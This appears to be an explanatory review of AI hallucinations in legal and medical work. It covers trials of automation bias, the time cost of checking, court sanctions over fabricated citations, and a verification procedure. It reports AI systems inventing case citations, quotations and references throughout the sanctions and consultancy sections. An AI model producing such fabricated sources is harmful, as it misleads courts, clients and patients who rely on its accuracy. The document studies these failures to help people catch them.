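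The type of explanation may matter more than its length. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. The last two were each about 200 words long. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. The ranked list raised it by 2.5 points, which could have been chance.

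In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis (25% to 31%). This gives little support to the study's conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors. Some of the benefit of showing the reasoning probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. A ranked list of diagnoses looks riskier, since radiologists who saw one adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. All these rates for wrong diagnoses rest on few cases, because each format produced only four to seven wrong answers.

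### Law students with and without AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of two AI tools. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources, and o1-preview is an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The participants were 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. In the design described in the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, each student completed six assignments, two with each tool and two without AI.

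Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also saved time on five of the six assignments, 14% to 37% with Vincent AI and 12% to 28% with o1-preview, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). *Ready for Primetime*, published by vLex, the company that makes Vincent AI, reports that the researchers found three hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI, four in the work done without AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. Each total covers at most 254 assignments, so the gap between three and four is not a meaningful difference, and even 11 is a small number. The counts also leave out any hallucinations that students noticed and removed, so they don't measure how well the students caught them.

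A later trial raised the possibility that AI makes good work worse. Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota had about 100 law students write a memo without AI and then revise it with AI. According to TaxProf Blog's summary, weak drafts tended to improve and first-rate ones to decline. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* suggests fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI as causes. Chance could also explain the decline, because a draft that scores unusually well owes part of its score to luck, and the next version will tend to score lower whether or not the student uses AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that all participants had AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group to rule this out.

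Coming across a fabrication may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of legal AI in India, surveyed 380 law students, and those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. But students who check more often will also find more invented citations, so the checking could instead explain why they came across them.

### Ways of presenting a result

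In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from GPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case warnings, the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Planted errors are also probably easier for other models to spot than natural errors, which models tend to share.

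| What people saw | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's verdict under a headline | No significant change in discernment, whether people had to see it or could choose |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Better judgment of which answers were right, but no more right answers |
| Accuracy score and traffic light from other models | Diagnostic reasoning up 7.6 points |
| Ranked list of diagnoses | No significant gain over no AI |
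| Step-by-step reasoning | Accuracy up 12.2 points over no AI |
| Pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge | Little effect at first; half as many unresolved alerts after coaching and faster software |

None of these experiments isolated the effect of a link to the deciding passage. Vincent AI gives its users legal sources, but it differs from o1-preview in too many other ways to attribute its lower count to the links. It is still plausible that links help. *Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals* (Tandon, 2026) reports an emergency doctor's account of an AI system that suggested acute kidney failure because of a high creatinine level. The doctor traced the laboratory value to an earlier admission. A score of 60% would have given the doctor only a general reason to be careful.

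Another option is to make people commit to a decision before they see the model's. AI Consult works roughly this way, because it reads each part of the notes only after the clinician has filled it in. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. A checker for legal briefs could run after the lawyer has chosen a case but before the argument depends on it. Nobody at Penda compared this order with showing the AI's opinion first, so its effect on automation bias is unknown.

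### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in "The Verification-Value Paradox", argues that the time lawyers save with AI is spent verifying its output, which often leaves little net benefit. If a brief takes ten hours to write and AI saves 14% to 37% of that, as Vincent AI did, the time saved is enough to check eight to 22 citations at ten minutes each. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) goes further and describes verification as the dominant use of time in AI-assisted legal drafting.

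The sum exaggerates the problem, because a careful lawyer who writes without AI also reads the cases she cites. Only the extra checking counts against the tool. The time savings that Schwarcz and colleagues measured also already account for any time the students spent checking. But the students faced no judge, and a lawyer who could be sanctioned would probably check more and save less time.

One reply to Yuvaraj is that software can do much of the checking. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes letting a model guess freely and using a strict, rule-based verifier to reject anything that fails. This already works for mathematical proofs. In law, looking up whether a citation exists comes close to this kind of check, but no comparable verifier can check whether a case supports a claim. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that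 AI can reliably verify research.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a model more when its answer is hard to verify, so easier checks could also reduce automation bias. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because sanctions cost more than checking. The hundreds of lawyers in Charlotin's database suggest that the threat of sanctions doesn't persuade every lawyer to check, and making checks quicker may do more than raising the penalty.

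How much time a checker saves depends mainly on whether the lawyer still reads the cited pages for the citations it passes. If she does, the tool catches some errors she would have missed but saves her almost no reading. If she doesn't, it saves most of the reading, but a few bad citations get through. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists her choices when full verification would take a lot of time: decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts she can check, verify everything however long it takes, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. The last choice saves the most time, but it may leave her liable for errors she didn't check for.

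## What courts and professional rules require people to verify

Lawyers who sign a brief are responsible for every citation in it, even if AI drafted the text, a colleague checked it and a tool found nothing wrong. Courts in the United States and England have based this mostly on duties that predate AI. The rules allow more freedom in work that never reaches a court, such as summarising contracts.

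### What American lawyers must check

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) summarises the parts about checking. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand a tool's benefits and risks, or to draw on someone who does. The duty of candour requires them to carefully review any output they use in court, so that they tell the court nothing false. The duty of supervision requires managers to set clear AI policies and make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them.

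The opinion sets no fixed amount of checking, because how much is enough depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. She need not read every contract herself if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a sample against the contracts and found them accurate. This gives some support to an office that relies on its own acceptance test. But the ABA did not specify a sample size, and a tool that gets a quarter of contracts wrong still has about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right.

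A lawyer can't decide that a citation in a court filing isn't worth the time to check. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that whoever submits a filing must read the authorities it cites to make sure they are real, correctly quoted and accurately described. Confirming that the cases exist and deal with roughly the right subject isn't enough. The violation happens "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a program invented the case.

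### England after *Ayinde*

In June 2025 the High Court in London decided two cases together under the name *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also found grounds to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister, but chose not to.

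The judges thought guidance alone had failed. They told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that the court would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

### What a signature promises

After *Mata v. Avianca*, the case of Steven Schwartz's invented decisions, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered a rule requiring anyone who filed a document to certify either that no generative AI had helped prepare it or that a human had checked the AI's text. The court dropped the proposal after public comment. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that many of the thirteen comments called the rule unnecessary because existing rules already required accuracy.

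Texas's state courts may go further. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (June 2026), anyone who signs a filing would be vouching that they have checked it for errors and that it contains no fabricated citations, quotations or holdings. In appeals, they would also be vouching for citations to the trial record.

The rule's wording on fabrication is strict. Signers promise only "to the best of" their knowledge that a filing isn't groundless, but the promise about fabrication has no such qualification, so a lawyer who made an honest but careless check could break the rule. Other parts are more lenient, requiring judges to presume good faith, keep any sanction proportionate, and try or rule out lesser sanctions before striking a filing or dismissing a case. The rule also doesn't cover disputes over how to interpret a real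 case, so it may not reach the subtler misstatements that checking tools most often miss.

The Supreme Court of Texas took comments until 1 September and expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026. In early September, its *Rules Advisories* still listed only the preliminary approval, so anyone filing in Texas should check the final wording.

### Four sanctions decisions

In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), Judge Bush punished two Tennessee lawyers over appeals that arose from a town's fireworks show. *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in an Oregon federal court, began as a family dispute over a winery. The table compares these decisions with *Fletcher* and *LNU*.

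| Case | What was false | Checking the lawyers claimed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | 16 invented quotations and 5 misstatements of law or fact | Use of "publicly available versions of the cases" | $2,500 |
| *Whiting*, March 2026 | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact | They refused to say | $15,000 each, plus the other side's legal fees and double costs |
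| *LNU*, June 2026 | Two non-existent cases and two misattributed quotations in the opening brief, with more errors in the reply | The firm told its junior writers to check | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
| *Couvrette*, December 2025 and March 2026 | 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations from real authorities | None that the judge could find | $110,204 in fines and fees; the clients' claims dismissed |

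A good case did not protect the lawyers in *LNU* or *Fletcher*. The immigrants in *LNU* won their appeal, and the *Fletcher* court cancelled the sanctions that the lawyer's firm had appealed.

The lawyer in *Fletcher* first blamed the false quotations in her brief on inaccurate case summaries from public websites. The judges checked the summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the quotations there. When they asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. They didn't believe her, and because she described no steps to verify the facts in her brief, they concluded that she had taken none. Elrod wrote that a more forthcoming answer would probably have earned a lighter penalty.

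In *LNU*, the lawyers said that two invented cases in their brief, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", were typing errors. They offered to replace them with *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, real decisions with different volume and page numbers. Neither real decision supported the main point for which the brief had cited the invented one. "Eduardo" had also appeared in the firm's brief for a different client. At the hearing, one lawyer denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible. The Ninth Circuit held that honesty includes admitting what you don't know, and said the punishment was severe because the lawyers had repeatedly failed to be candid.

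The *Whiting* court asked the lawyers how they had checked their citations. They replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it, and they claimed privilege. Judge Bush held that whether and how a lawyer checks citations is not privileged, so lawyers should expect to explain their checks. The court also checked every citation. One was to a Sixth Circuit decision called "Berg v. Knox County", which no document on Westlaw cited except the lawyers' own brief. The court never expressly found that AI was responsible, as LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out.

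### Fines, fees and candour

The Oregon judge in *Couvrette* set fines of $15,500 using the state appeals court's rates of $500 for each non-existent case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. He worried that lawyers might treat such fines as a cost of doing business, so he added $94,704 of the other side's legal fees. Fines alone can be less than the cost of checking. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, a ten-minute check of one citation costs $50. If 5% of citations were invented and the court caught every one, skipping that check would cost an average of $25 in fines.

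He also objected to the lead lawyer's amended briefs, which left out the invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill AI, the clients appealed in July 2026, and the lead lawyer, who says he never used AI, has asked the court to withdraw the sanctions.

NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) contrasts *Couvrette* with another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, in which a firm cited two invented cases. The firm promptly admitted it and took remedial steps, and the court was satisfied. In a third case, *Doiban*, the fine would have been at least $16,500 under the schedule of penalties, but the court limited it to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and changed the office's procedures. Candour clearly helps, but nobody can say how much, because these cases also differ in the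 number of errors.

Other circumstances can also reduce a penalty. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a former federal prosecutor had filed an AI-drafted brief without checking it and then was not candid about it. The court limited the sanction to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professional consequences.

Errors like these can also harm clients. Buckley (2026) reports in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* that the court dismissed one party's petition and, in a separate case, struck another party's response.

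### Using AI to check AI

*Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal of September 2025, is the clearest example of a lawyer relying on AI to check AI. The lawyer wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT improve the writing, and used other AI programs to check the result for errors. He didn't read the new version before filing it. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated, and the court fined him $10,000.

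The *Noland* court held that lawyers can't delegate citation checking to "AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology", and the Ninth Circuit has since quoted that passage with approval. A better checker might have caught the false quotations in time, but it would not have fulfilled the lawyer's duty to read the cases. The decision does not stop lawyers from using a checker in addition to reading the cases themselves.

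It also shows a risk in asking AI to polish a finished text. The lawyer thought of ChatGPT as a writing aid, so he had no particular reason to look for new quotations.

### Responsibility for a colleague's work

Unlicensed law graduates drafted the briefs in *LNU*, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. The firm said it had banned AI, but the Ninth Circuit considered the ban irrelevant and suggested that the arrangement may have broken the rules on supervising non-lawyer staff.

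Supervisors can also face sanctions for another lawyer's filing. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes a California lawyer fined mainly for failing to oversee a colleague, and notes that such cases appear to be rare. Courts more often punish everyone who signed the filing, as a Kansas judge did in a patent case described in Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026).

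In *Couvrette*, the lead lawyer came from California, so the court's rules required him to work with an Oregon lawyer. The Oregon lawyer signed none of the false briefs, but the judge still ordered him to pay 15% of the legal fees, or $14,206, because he had exercised no oversight at all. The judge added that lawyers in this position don't ordinarily have to confirm the lead lawyer's citations.

### Checking the other side's citations

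Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch false citations. In *Whiting*, a footnote in the city's brief prompted the court's inquiry, but in *LNU*, the government's lawyers answered a brief containing two invented cases without mentioning them. A judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noticed several bad citations in a company's motion and waited to see what the other side would do. The opposing lawyers pointed out only one non-existent quotation.

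Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees in which both sides filed invented citations. In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

None of these courts punished a lawyer for missing an opponent's fabrication, but missing one can cost money. The *Noland* court refused to make the fined lawyer pay his opponents' fees because those opponents had not alerted it to the false quotations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court. Looking up the other side's cases takes minutes and may win the argument. A lawyer who repeats an opponent's citation in her own brief also takes responsibility for it, since the duty to read covers every citation, whatever its source.

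### Mistakes in judges' orders

Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* notes that judges and their clerks have also made these mistakes. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations or other errors. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the other. Both drafts were issued before the usual review.

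A lawyer's fabricated citations can also end up in a court order. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that cited two non-existent cases. The appeals court cancelled the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

Even court decisions about false citations contain errors. The *LNU* order swaps the hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues found for two legal research tools, giving 17% for Westlaw's and 33% for Lexis's. It also once places *Noland* in volume 336 of the California Appellate Reports, but the case is in volume 114 of that series and volume 336 of a different one. *Fletcher* cites page 151 of the *Mata* decision, which begins on page 443. These look like ordinary human errors, and they did not affect the outcome of either case. A lookup tool could catch the wrong volume and page, but catching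 the swapped percentages would require comparing the order with the study.

### People without lawyers

People who represent themselves must also file accurate documents, and the Texas proposal covers them expressly. In December 2025 an Ohio judge fined a man $1,500 in a dispute over disability benefits, restricted his future filings and dismissed his case. Mealey's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025) lists fabricated citations among several reasons. A Colorado court was more lenient in *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024). It accepted a tenant's apology for citing invented cases and imposed no sanction, but warned that it might do so next time.

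It seems fair to ask everyone not to file invented cases, but it is harder to ask everyone to verify their citations when many American decisions are in databases that charge for access. Nobody can honestly vouch for a case they can't read, so the safest course is to cite only cases available from a free database or a public law library, and to explain the rest of the argument without citations. The brief may be shorter as a result, but that will usually do less harm than including an invented case.

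### Doctors, scholars and consultants

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI and should be able to give a reason for following or rejecting its advice. This differs from the lawyers' rule because a doctor often can't check the advice against a single source and has to weigh it against the patient's record, current guidelines and an examination.

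The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors makes human authors responsible for everything in a paper, including AI-generated text, and doesn't accept AI as an author. It tells authors to review AI output carefully and make sure quoted material has full citations. Journals can retract a paper that breaks these rules. Conferences can reject one, as ICLR did with hundreds of papers containing fabricated references.

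Consultants answer mainly to their clients. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report on welfare compliance to the Australian government under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The government said the recommendations had not changed.

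Rudge observed that the new version often replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims were not based on any particular source. The lawyers in *LNU* had the same problem when they looked for real cases to fit statements already in their brief. Anyone correcting an invented reference first has to check whether the claim is true.

### A sign-off procedure

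These rules support dividing the work between software and the person who signs. The table includes a *citator*, a service that lists how later courts have treated a decision.

| Question | What a tool may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the name, number, court and year | Open the source |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Search the source for the words | Compare them and read the surrounding text |
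| Does the source support the claim? | Suggest passages and flag doubtful claims | Read the source and decide |
| Is it still good law or current guidance? | Run a citator or look for retractions | Read whatever the search finds |
| Do the facts match the file? | List each fact with its exhibit or record | Open the exhibit or record |

Before a document goes out:

1. Settle the final text. If anyone uses AI on it again, even to improve the style, repeat the checks.
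2. Run the tools and investigate every flag.
3. Have the signer read every cited source, including those that the tools passed. A junior colleague's check is useful, but under *LNU* and *Whiting* it doesn't replace the signer's own reading.
4. Remove any source that nobody could open, and any claim that depended on it.
5. Record who read each source, when and where they found it, and which AI tools helped with the draft. Write this as if a judge might ask for it, since the *Whiting* court did.

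Opinion 512 allows a firm to accept a tested tool's summaries for internal work, but any statement taken from such a summary into a court filing needs a full check.

If an error comes to light after filing:

1. Tell the court and the other side immediately, without waiting for them to notice.
2. Describe the error plainly. "This case does not exist" is a disclosure, whereas "the citation contains an error" was not enough for the Ninth Circuit.
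3. Explain how it happened, and if you don't know yet, say so.
4. Withdraw the claim as well as the citation, unless a source that you have now read supports it.
5. Check the rest of the document, then other work by the same author or from the same template. The second brief citing "Eduardo" shows why.
6. Keep the drafts and the AI conversations, because the court may ask about them.

Most of this also suits other professions. A doctor who finds an invented detail in a discharge letter should correct the record and contact anyone who may have acted on that detail, starting with the patient.
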